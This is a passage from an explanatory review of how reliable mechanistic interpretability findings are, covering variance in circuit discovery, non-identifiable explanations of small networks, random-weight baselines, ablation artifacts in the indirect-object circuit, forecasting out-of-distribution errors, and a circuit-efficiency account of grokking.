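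Mahale varied seven choices, using only options that other researchers had already implemented:

- seven discovery objectives, which determine how the search scores edges
- seven ablation methods
- four ways of altering the prompts to supply replacement values
- four evaluation metrics
- three thresholds for how well a circuit must perform
- two variants of the prompts
- five random seeds, which determine which prompts enter the sample

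Some ablation methods do not use altered prompts, so the full grid had 18,480 combinations. One discovery objective crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a simple claim, of the sort a company might file with a regulator, about whether the circuit lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed in size.

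Mahale registered the grid, the program and the decision rules before the main run, and wrote two abstracts in advance so that neither outcome could be presented as a surprise. The results would count as unstable if more than 20 percent of pairs of analyses led to different claims, and 73.2 percent did. The most common claim, reached in 41.1 percent of the analyses, was that the circuit is distributed and mainly in the early layers. The second most common, reached in 28.5 percent, was that it is sparse and mainly in the late layers.

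One might hope to solve the problem by standardizing whichever choice causes the most trouble. Mahale calculated how often two analyses would still disagree if they shared a given setting:

| What the two analyses have in common | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Way of altering the prompts | 70.9% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
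| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |

Of the seven choices, agreeing on the metric reduces disagreement the most, but not nearly enough. Circuit size makes a much larger difference, but it is a result of the analysis, not a choice. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and left size out of the claim, 27.1 percent of pairs still differed on the layers.

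The two most common claims, "mainly late" and "mainly early", could describe the same computation at two scales, since the result depends on circuit size. A search that keeps ten edges may find only the last steps before the output, while one that keeps thousands includes much of the network. But size cannot explain why circuits of equal size still disagree about a quarter of the time.

Mahale also compared the results with circuits of the same sizes made of randomly chosen edges. Among circuits of equal size, 42.3 percent of random pairs led to different claims, compared with 27.5 percent of discovered pairs, so the searches were finding something real about the model. The random circuits looked more stable than the discovered ones when all sizes were pooled, with 67.7 percent of pairs leading to different claims, but this was an artifact of the large circuits. A random circuit with 1,000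 or more edges touches practically every component, so all such circuits lead to the same claim.

These percentages give every combination of settings in the grid equal weight. Two analysts would probably choose more similar settings than two combinations picked at random, so they might disagree less often. The surviving analyses were also unbalanced. One metric almost always yielded a circuit while the other three usually did not, so that metric accounts for 52 percent of them. A claim about layers is much cruder than a claim about what particular heads do. The grid also does not include the kind of evidence that Wang and colleagues obtained by reversing the signals that indicate which name to suppress.

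The study covers one model and one task. Mahale registered a replication on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it by publication.

Even so, the results show how easily an analyst could find what she expects. In 43.6 percent of the successful analyses, the circuit lay mainly in the late layers. Someone who expected late layers and tried five of these analyses at random would have a 94 percent chance of getting at least one that matched her expectation (1 − 0.564⁵). Every setting she used would be defensible, but a reader who saw only the matching analysis would learn very little from it. Writing down her expectation beforehand would not help unless she also wrote down the settings.

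### Many perfect explanations of a tiny network

Mahale's circuits were all imperfect, so a stricter standard might have left only the right one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this idea on networks small enough for them to check nearly every possible explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux and colleagues asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense.

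They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then enumerated its circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these, they looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates that matched the neurons' activity. They found about 536 such interpretations per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

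Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. Using a form of activation patching, they found 159 ways of matching one algorithm or the other to the network so that every intervention had the effect the algorithm implied, including some for each algorithm.

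As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even when they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so someone who cares only about the algorithm would count far fewer incompatible explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs apart from noise, and a wrong explanation has more chances to fail on a richer task. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not arise in large language models, but say that anyone who thinks it doesn't needs to show why. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in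 the last few layers alone.

All 85 circuits give the right answer to every XOR problem, so correctly predicting the network's output does not favor any of them. A useful test would be one for which the explanations imply different results, such as disabling a neuron that only one of the circuits includes and observing the effect on the intact network. Even this may not single out one circuit, because two parts of a network can each be sufficient to produce the behavior.

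Some researchers would accept this result, and Méloux and colleagues consider that reasonable if the purpose of an explanation is to predict or control the network. Physicists, similarly, can describe a planet's motion in terms of forces or energy and get the same predictions, so they use whichever is convenient. However, explanations that give the same predictions on every input tested so far may give different ones on other inputs, and then the choice between them matters.

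### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Their standard analysis found spots in the brain that seemed to respond. As in the study of infant experiences and later traits, the analysis made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance, and it did not correct for their number.

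*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this story to argue that interpretability has a similar problem. Several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. To demonstrate this, the paper runs 300 film-review sentences through a randomly initialized version of BERT, a language model. Several patterns in the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, also predicted this better than chance.

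Correcting for the number of tests would remove most of the correlations. This fits Hitchcock and Sober's view, since the correction makes after-the-fact searching safer without requiring a prediction. The probe is a harder case because its accuracy was cross-validated, so researchers scored it on sentences they had not used to train it. Its successful predictions were still no evidence that the network had learned anything about film reviews. Even random weights preserve some information about which words a sentence contains, and a probe can use that information. The predictions supported the claim that the activations contain some information about sentiment, but not the claim that the network computes it.

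The paper's remedy is to apply the same method to a suitable baseline and check whether the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. Suppose an analyst randomizes the weights in 20 different ways and the trained network outscores all 20 copies. If training made no difference, this would happen by luck one time in 21, or a little under 5 percent. She can also randomize a single block of the network, shuffle the labels on the examples, or use a copy from partway through training. Each baseline rules out a different mundane explanation, and several take very little compute, even for large models.

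Mahale used randomly chosen edges as a baseline of this type, and the discovered circuits beat it at equal sizes. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes beating a random baseline as a low bar. All the explanations of the XOR network might beat one and still conflict. When the evidence cannot distinguish between explanations, the paper recommends reporting all that fit.

### Three accounts of networks that combine permutations

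Conflicting explanations have also led to a dispute among researchers over networks that learn to combine permutations. A permutation is a way of rearranging a list, and a list of five items has 120 of them. The network receives two permutations and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one and then the other. This is an example of a group operation. There are only 14,400 possible inputs, the networks have one hidden layer, and mathematicians understand the task completely.

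In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) proposed that these networks convert their inputs into matrices, multiply them in the hidden layer, and convert the product back into a permutation. Each matrix represents a permutation, and multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their permutations. They gave four lines of evidence for this account.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup for five and six items and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that the input to a typical neuron took only a few distinct values. Each value corresponded to a coset, which here means a set of permutations such as all those that put item 5 in first place. On their account, the network works by elimination:

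1. A neuron adds one number that depends on the first permutation and another that depends on the second.
2. Training tunes these numbers so that they cancel whenever the combined permutation puts a certain item in a certain place.
3. If the neuron fires, the numbers did not cancel, so that item is not in that place.
4. Neurons for all 25 pairings of items and places together determine the answer.

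Stander and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. They also worked hard to understand why their interpretation differed so much from the one Chughtai and colleagues gave for the same kind of network, and concluded that it is very difficult to be confident about an interpretation even in such a simple setting.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both groups had missed. The matrices of Chughtai and colleagues do appear in the network, and they rearrange a small set of vectors. For permutations of five items, a typical set is five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. A neuron's input from one permutation depends only on where that permutation sends one of these vectors. The permutations that send the vector to the same place form a coset, which explains the pattern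 Stander and colleagues saw. Each earlier account had described part of the same mechanism.

Wu and colleagues checked their explanation by turning it into a compact proof, a verifier that uses an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy. For 45 percent of the networks they trained on five items, the verifier guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy, and it ran three times as fast as checking every input. They could not obtain a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

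This is good evidence that their account is more complete, at least for the networks where the guarantee was high. It is weaker evidence against the earlier accounts, since someone might find a better way to turn those into a verifier. More than half of the networks did not receive the 95 percent guarantee, possibly because some of them work differently or because the verifier was too conservative.

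Forecasts of the networks' answers could not have settled the dispute, because the networks Stander and colleagues studied had learned the task perfectly and both sides expected correct answers to all 14,400 inputs. Wu and colleagues also developed their account by examining existing networks, so by most definitions it was fitted after the fact. Its advantage is that it explains more of what the weights do. A wrong or incomplete account would also probably have produced a poor guarantee.

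### Whether different circuits do different things

If two accounts of a permutation network can turn out to describe the same mechanism, perhaps Mahale's conflicting circuits do too. Makou and colleagues had argued for this possibility in June 2026. They studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C", and should continue with "D". Four conditions each used tokens from one frequency band, from rare to common, and a control condition used a natural mixture. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models and obtained 75 circuits.

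Circuits from different frequency bands looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But the edges that seemed specific to one band also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges that most bands shared were enough to recover at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Without these tests, a researcher could easily have concluded that the models use one mechanism for rare tokens and another for common ones. Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference phantom specialization. They suggest that many sets of edges are interchangeable, and that small differences in the prompts affect which one a search returns.

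They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to copy from the prompt or give a memorized answer, depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of these networks used different components for the two tasks. The same analysis correctly detected the differences in both circuits and functions. It could still have missed very small effects in the Pythia models, or differences in how individual components treat different positions in the text.

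Mahale responds to this objection by testing whether the circuits from the grid succeed on the same examples. Two circuits were either both right or both wrong on about 60 percent of examples, which is about as often as circuits with those accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

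That conclusion is probably right for the grid as a whole, but it is weaker evidence that the circuits use different mechanisms. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and circuits of that size were right only about half the time. If being right means preferring the correct name to the other one, they performed at about chance, and there is little reason to expect two such circuits to succeed on the same examples. The larger circuits were about 95 percent accurate, and kappa was below 0.05 for them too. But they made few errors, and those errors might come from how each analysis disturbed the rest of the network rather than from how the circuit does the task.

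Makou and colleagues also kept the search method and changed the tokens, while Mahale changed the method and used another task and model. Repeated searches with one method may find interchangeable circuits, while searches with different methods may not. A direct test would be to take only those of Mahale's circuits that perform the task well, keep the edges that most of them share, and run those edges alone. If they did nearly as well as the full circuits, most of the disagreement would come from edges that hardly affect performance.

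## Circuit hypotheses tested on new inputs

To choose between explanations that fit the same data, researchers need inputs on which the explanations imply different results. For the three-step algorithm for the indirect-object task, such inputs could be sentences in which both names occur twice, because the algorithm then has no name left to output. Wang and colleagues tried these sentences on the full model but did not check whether their circuit behaved the same way.

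Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran both the model and the circuit. They used three kinds of prompts, and "IO" in the names of two of them stands for the indirect object, Mary:

- **Base:** the usual sentence, in which "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once.
- **DoubleIO:** the same sentence with "Mary was happy." inserted before "John gave a drink to".
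- **TripleIO:** the same again, with "Mary sat on a bench." inserted as well.

If the model followed the algorithm literally, it would favor neither name in DoubleIO or TripleIO. Nainani and colleagues also consider a looser reading, in which the model suppresses whichever name occurs most often. It would then answer "John" to the TripleIO prompts.

The experiment used 200 generated prompts of each kind and measured the logit difference for the full model and for the 26-head circuit with the other heads mean-ablated. Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's.

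| Measure | Base | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's logit difference | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

Under the algorithm, repeating Mary's name should have reduced the logit difference to about zero, but it fell by only 39 percent on DoubleIO and 65 percent on TripleIO. Nainani and colleagues say that the model still preferred the right name about 89 percent of the time on DoubleIO. However, a logit difference of 2.1 on a single prompt would make "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John", which also gives 89 percent. The figure therefore seems to describe the model's typical confidence rather than how often it was right.

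If the circuit carried out the algorithm, it should have failed on both new kinds of prompts, but it got almost all of them right. On TripleIO its logit difference was more than two and a half times the model's, so it was a poor description of the model even though it did the task very well.

### How the ablation gave away the answer

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers isolate it. They call the effect "S2 hacking", after the label for the second occurrence of the subject, John. It works as follows:

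1. The original circuit consists of heads at particular positions in the sentence. The heads that detect repetition belong to it only at the second "John", because no other position had much effect on ordinary sentences.
2. Mean-ablating everything outside the circuit therefore removes what the same heads would have signaled about the second "Mary".
3. The four heads that direct the name movers receive a signal that John's name has occurred before, but no such signal about Mary's.
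4. They steer the name movers away from "John", and the name movers copy "Mary".

In the full model, the signal about Mary gets through, and one of the four directing heads divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, the same head attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary". Nainani and colleagues traced this imbalance back through two heads in layer 5 to a repetition-detecting head in layer 3. Two other directing heads attend mainly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may help explain why the model still tends to answer correctly.

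The problem is that the researcher needs to know the answer to define the circuit's positions. She keeps the repetition signal at the second "John" because John is the wrong answer, and cuts it off everywhere else. This choice reveals very little about the answer on ordinary sentences, where John's is the only repeated name, but it determines which name the circuit will suppress on the new sentences.

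An analyst who had tested only the circuit would have found near-perfect performance on prompts not used to build it. By most definitions of novelty, this would have counted as a successful and surprising prediction. Only the comparison with the full model showed that the result was an artifact of the ablation.

### The heads and the algorithm

Nainani and colleagues then searched for the circuits that the full model uses on the new prompts, with the same path-patching method that produced the original. They found the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections. The only additions were connections from the extra occurrences of "Mary", 10 for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO, so the original connections make up 92 and 85 percent of the new circuits' totals. The new circuits recovered 77 percent of the model's logit difference on DoubleIO and 78 percent on TripleIO, compared with 90 percent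 for the original circuit on ordinary sentences.

This is good evidence that these heads matter, because the model could have used other heads for the new sentences. The overlap in heads is better evidence than the overlap in edges. The new circuits kept every old edge and added to them, but when Nainani and colleagues searched the whole model for additional name movers, they found no other head with a large enough direct effect to qualify.

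The algorithm did worse as a forecast. It correctly implied that a second "Mary" would reduce performance, but it was wrong about how much. Wang and colleagues had treated the drop they saw on similar prompts as a success for their account, while Nainani and colleagues emphasize the performance that remained. Both readings are reasonable because they compare the algorithm with different rivals. The drop favors the algorithm over the hypothesis that repetition makes no difference. But the drop was only partial, as we would expect if the model weighs repetition together with other clues, so the result favors that hypothesis over the algorithm.

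One such clue might be that the person mentioned last is doing the giving. A rule that avoids the last name mentioned gives "Mary" for all three kinds of prompts, though it doesn't explain why extra occurrences of "Mary" hurt performance. Nainani and colleagues found a different clue. The model did better when Mary was named before John, and a head in layer 2 attended more strongly to whichever name came first. They noticed the effect of order before they looked for a head to explain it, so this part of their account is an accommodation. Order also cannot be the only tiebreaker, because the model would then favor each name about half the time in a balanced set of prompts, and the average logit difference would be close to zero.

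Circuits have been less faithful under other changes to the task. Rai and colleagues varied features such as the number of people in the sentence, and compared seven pairs of indirect-object variants in GPT-2 small by testing each variant's circuit on the other's prompts. In six pairs only one circuit remained faithful, and in the seventh neither did. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a more worrying case, in which researchers patched in a circuit from one sentence to encourage plural verbs in another, but the model shifted toward singular verbs.

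These failures are stronger evidence of different mechanisms than a difference in edges alone. Makou and colleagues repeated their copying study on a smaller scale with subject-verb agreement, and again found that circuits with different edges worked on each other's inputs.

### Reproducing the model's mistakes

Researchers discovered S2 hacking because the circuit outperformed the model it was supposed to explain. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the same discrepancy on ordinary prompts. They separated the prompts a model answers correctly from those it gets wrong, then checked how often a circuit gives exactly the same answer as the model in each group. If the circuit is right where the model is wrong, that counts as a disagreement.

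GPT-2 small got only 884 of 100,000 ordinary indirect-object prompts wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested the original circuit on all of these and on 10,000 of the others, along with circuits from three automated methods. With mean ablation, the results were:

| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
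| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The original circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 in this study, so the usual score did not reveal the problem. The three-step algorithm would do even worse on the model's errors. It would reproduce none of them, because it always gives the right name on ordinary prompts. Yet it would agree with the model on 99.1 percent of all prompts, slightly more than the original circuit does. Anything that does the task well will have high overall agreement with the model, so such agreement is weak evidence that a circuit works like the model.

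The model might have been so nearly undecided when it made these errors that any small disturbance would change its answer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared the errors with correct answers on which the model was about equally undecided. The original circuit still agreed with 94.9 percent of those correct answers and only 14.8 percent of the errors. On multiple-choice science questions, however, near-indecision explained much more of the gap between correct answers and errors. For one Llama circuit, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0 to 46.7 percent after matching, below its 54.9 percent on errors.

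One exception to this pattern is an automatically found circuit in a small network that completes Python documentation, which reproduced 69.4 percent of the network's errors and 65.6 percent of its correct answers. The results also depend on the ablation method. When Zhang and colleagues replaced outputs with values from a single altered prompt instead of averages, the original indirect-object circuit reproduced 40.6 percent of the errors, but its agreement on correct answers fell to about 91 percent.

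Three of the methods in the table are designed to match the model's outputs, right or wrong, but the examples they search on include few of the model's errors. Giving errors half the total weight in one method raised its agreement with the model on errors from 9.3 to 37.0 percent, but lowered its agreement on correct answers from 98.7 to 91.0 percent.

Zhang and colleagues had more success by adding parts to the original circuit. They searched for heads, at particular positions, that would help it reproduce the model's errors, and added 63 of them. They then froze the circuit and tested it on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong. The circuit's agreement with the model on these errors rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same structure raised agreement on errors to between 17 and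 41 percent. Pushing every answer a little toward the repeated name, with the same loss on correct answers, raised it to 20 percent.

The new prompts came from the same templates as the old ones, so this result mainly rules out overfitting. Zhang and colleagues also tested what the added parts do. In one prompt, Courtney gives a bone to Sara, and the model wrongly answers "Courtney". For the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced, they replaced the information the circuit drew from the object, such as "bone", with information from the word "snack". This corrected the answer in 107 cases. When they also held the outputs of the four directing heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared.

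So the object being given affects which name the model suppresses, which we would not expect from the three-step algorithm. The original account seems to describe a real mechanism but leave out other influences on it. The larger circuit that includes them has 89 heads at particular positions instead of 26, and nobody has yet summarized what it does in three steps.

### Circuits that unrelated tasks share

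Researchers often test a circuit by predicting that the model will fail at the task without it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show that this prediction can come true for the wrong reason. They studied five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, questions about the colors of objects, and two sets of science questions.

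For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every unit contributed to the answer and kept the top 10 percent. The task's circuit consisted of the units that recurred in at least half of the examples. They then measured two properties:

- **Consistency** is the average share of an example's own circuit that the task's circuit covers.
- **Specificity** is how much more accuracy a task loses when researchers ablate its own circuit than when they ablate the other tasks' circuits.

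| Units in the circuit | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual neurons in MLP blocks | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks share most of their parts across addition problems, but removing the addition circuit harms addition hardly more than removing the circuit for science questions does. With circuits made of neurons, the damage is much more specific to the task, but different addition problems involve mostly different neurons. Neither kind of circuit is both stable across problems and specific to one task. Mean ablation gave similar results, with gaps of 1.6 points for heads and MLP blocks and 36.1 points for neurons, as did a second way of estimating the units' contributions.

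The circuits of heads and MLP blocks are unspecific because they overlap so much. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of these were MLP blocks, which probably do general work that every task needs. In most cases the circuits still passed a common check: ablating them did more damage than ablating random components of the same number and type. A prediction that ablating the addition circuit will impair addition would therefore usually be right. But it would be a poor test of whether the circuit is specifically for addition, because ablating another task's circuit would probably impair addition too. Ablating other tasks' circuits is a better control than ablating random components.

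Li and Subramani's results do not apply directly to the original indirect-object circuit, which contains only attention heads and leaves the MLP blocks running. They do suggest caution about the heads that GPT-2 small reused on DoubleIO and TripleIO, since two tasks can share heads either because they require the same algorithm or because those heads are useful for many things. Li and Subramani cite an earlier finding that in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, the indirect-object circuit shares 78 percent of its heads with the circuit for a task about colored objects. Larger models and tasks that need longer answers might give different results.

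### Forecasting which answers are right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, make the best case that mechanistic hypotheses have predictive value. They used internal variables to forecast whether a model would answer a given prompt correctly. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is about 65 times as large as GPT-2 small. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that researchers have no settled principles for deciding when a mechanism found in one model will occur in another. Huang and colleagues took only an abstract variable from the earlier work and searched for it again, so they did not need to assume that GPT-2's heads had counterparts in Llama.

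For the indirect-object task, the variable is whether the answer is the first or second name in the sentence. The distributed alignment search algorithm looks for directions in the model's activations that encode this variable. It takes pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly, swaps their activations along some directions, and adjusts the directions until the answers change as they should when the variable changes. Huang and colleagues call the result a causal variable because changing it changes the answer.

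Their first forecasting method, **counterfactual simulation**, checks whether a new prompt has produced a working value of this variable. With invented names, it goes like this:

1. The model reads a new prompt about Carl and Dana and answers "Dana", the second name.
2. The researcher copies the activations that should encode "second" into an old prompt about Ann and Bob, which the model had correctly answered with "Ann".
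3. If the copied activations do encode "second", the model should now answer "Bob".
4. She repeats this with other old prompts. The more often the model gives the implied answer, the more confidently she forecasts that "Dana" was correct.

The method assumes that a model that reliably gets a task right uses one systematic mechanism to do so. If the copied activations don't work in other prompts, the model probably produced the answer in some other way, and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

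**Value probing** takes less computation. The researcher trains a simple classifier on old prompts to identify the variable's value, "first" or "second", from the same directions. If the classifier gives the two values similar probabilities on a new prompt, she predicts that the network will answer it incorrectly.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two common ones that require no hypothesis about the mechanism. One uses the probability the model gives to its own answer as a measure of confidence. The other trains a probe to distinguish right from wrong answers, usually from the activations at the last token of the prompt. Besides indirect objects, they tested four tasks:

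- **PriceTag:** decide whether a price lies between two others.
- **RAVEL:** name the country a city is in.
- **MMLU:** answer multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects.
- **UnlearnHP:** follow an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books.

Each method's score was the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

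On familiar kinds of prompts, the causal variables had no clear advantage. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.999 on indirect objects, compared with 0.935 for the model's confidence. But the last-token probe did better on PriceTag (0.955 against 0.907), and confidence did slightly better on MMLU.

The differences were larger when Huang and colleagues changed features of the prompts that should not affect the answer. They chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy, such as using Chinese names, which reduced it from 98 to 83 percent on indirect objects. Some of the results are below, with the best of four versions of the confidence score:

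| Task and change | Model's confidence | Last-token probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| PriceTag, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| RAVEL, prompt in Japanese | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
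| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings tested. Value probing was much less reliable. The gap between counterfactual simulation and model confidence can grow as prompts become less familiar. In a further experiment with RAVEL, each prompt began with two example cities from one country. With Vietnamese examples, the model was 89 percent accurate, and both its confidence and counterfactual simulation scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 percent and the best confidence score fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

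### A mechanism or a useful signal

These forecasts are good evidence that Huang and colleagues found variables the model uses. They chose where to look and tuned their methods on familiar prompts, so they had not fitted the forecasts to the altered ones. They also trained the same kind of right-or-wrong probe on different parts of the model's activations, which shows what the causal analysis added. With Chinese names, the probe scored 0.806 on the causal variable and 0.541 on background activations that the analysis had set aside. The causal variable gave the higher score in seven of the ten altered settings. Two of the three exceptions were nearly ties, but with reworded indirect-object prompts, the probe scored 0.749 on the background activations and 0.665 on the causal variable.

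The forecasts are much weaker evidence for a full account of how the model does the task. Counterfactual simulation tests whether a value such as "second" is present and has its usual effect, not how the model arrived at that value. The three-step algorithm computes the answer's position by detecting repetition, but any other algorithm that computed the same position would lead to the same forecast. On MMLU, the variable is only the position of the chosen option, so the score of 0.810 required no knowledge of how Llama reasons about law or algebra.

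Huang and colleagues also found that, in general, the better a set of directions controlled the model's answer, the better it forecast errors. But some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer and still forecast errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these activations easily whether or not its final answer is right. A forecaster can therefore fail even when it relies on a real part of the mechanism, if the errors arise later.

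Conversely, a forecaster can succeed without any account of the mechanism. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median model solved 87.4 percent of the problems in digits but only 36.4 percent in English, 17.9 percent in Spanish and 6.8 percent in Italian.

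For each model, de Varda and colleagues identified the 1 percent of MLP units that contributed most to its answers to problems written in digits. They then measured how much those units contributed to its answer to each problem written in words. The answer was almost always wrong when the contribution was low, and more likely to be right, though still uncertain, when it was high. In Llama-3.1-8B, the units' contribution predicted right answers at least as well as probes trained on labeled examples.

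Entropy, a simpler measure computed only from the model's output, did as well as the units or better. It is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the units accounted for 11.0 percent of the variation in correctness in English and entropy for 11.9 percent. In Spanish, the units accounted for 5.3 percent and entropy for 20.4 percent. The units still added some information that entropy lacked. But de Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why their method works, and they do not connect the units to any algorithm. The units might be active in both formats because they carry out addition, or because they do something else that usually accompanies a right answer.

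A set of units with no known function can forecast errors, so successful forecasts alone cannot show that a proposed algorithm is correct. Such a signal may still help someone decide when to distrust an answer. But she has to run the model on the prompt first, so she can't use the signal to learn in advance which kinds of prompts to worry about. Similarly, Huang and colleagues learned that Chinese names caused trouble by testing them, not from the indirect-object algorithm.

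An algorithm gets more support when it correctly implies where the signal will fail. The three-step algorithm implies that the variable for "first" or "second" should become unreliable when both names occur twice, but stay reliable when an added sentence repeats only "John". A researcher could first write down both forecasts, then run counterfactual simulation on the two kinds of prompts and compare the scores. If the variable stayed just as reliable with both names repeated, she would have reason to doubt that Llama computes it by detecting repetition, even if the variable forecasts errors well elsewhere.

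## A theory of grokking that predicted new behaviors

A hypothesis about how training builds circuits can predict how networks will behave before anyone has trained them. A well-known example is a 2023 theory of grokking, a phenomenon that Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2021. A network that groks first memorizes its training examples, so it answers all of them correctly but does badly on any others. Long after its training accuracy has stopped improving, it starts to answer the others correctly too.

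Researchers usually study grokking with modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 97, 60 + 50 gives 13, and there are only 97², or 9,409, possible input pairs. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a small network on 1,882 of these pairs. The network memorized them within 2,000 steps but took about 33,000 to reach 99 percent accuracy on the rest.

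In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found what such a network computes once it has grokked. It treats each number as a rotation, like a position on a clock face. It combines the two rotations, then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The cosine is largest for the right answer. The network uses several clocks that run at different speeds, so a wrong answer that scores well on one will score badly on another. This circuit grows steadily while test accuracy is still poor. Why would training keep building a second circuit when the network already fits its training data?

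### The cost of a circuit

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, answered that the second circuit is cheaper. They use "circuit" loosely, for any internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits. The cost is measured in parameter norm, P, which is the square root of the sum of the network's squared weights. Many training methods include weight decay, which penalizes large weights:

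total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × P²

Here α is the strength of the weight decay. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A network that answers every training example correctly can still lower its prediction loss by making the right logits larger, which makes it more confident.
2. Larger logits generally require larger weights, and weight decay penalizes those.
3. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with little parameter norm.
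4. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the first and weakening the second.
5. If the generalizing circuit also develops more slowly, the network memorizes first and generalizes later.

Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation that replaced the two circuits with lookup tables of adjustable strength. Test performance improved after a delay when the generalizing table needed less parameter norm to produce the same output and grew more slowly than the memorizing table. When it needed more parameter norm, test performance never improved, and when both tables grew at the same speed, there was no delay. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks meet them.

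Nanda and colleagues had already suggested in an appendix that the generalizing solution needs smaller weights for the same training loss. The 2023 theory added an account of how the required weight size depends on the amount of training data. A memorizing circuit has to store each new example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, while a circuit that performs addition can stay the same.

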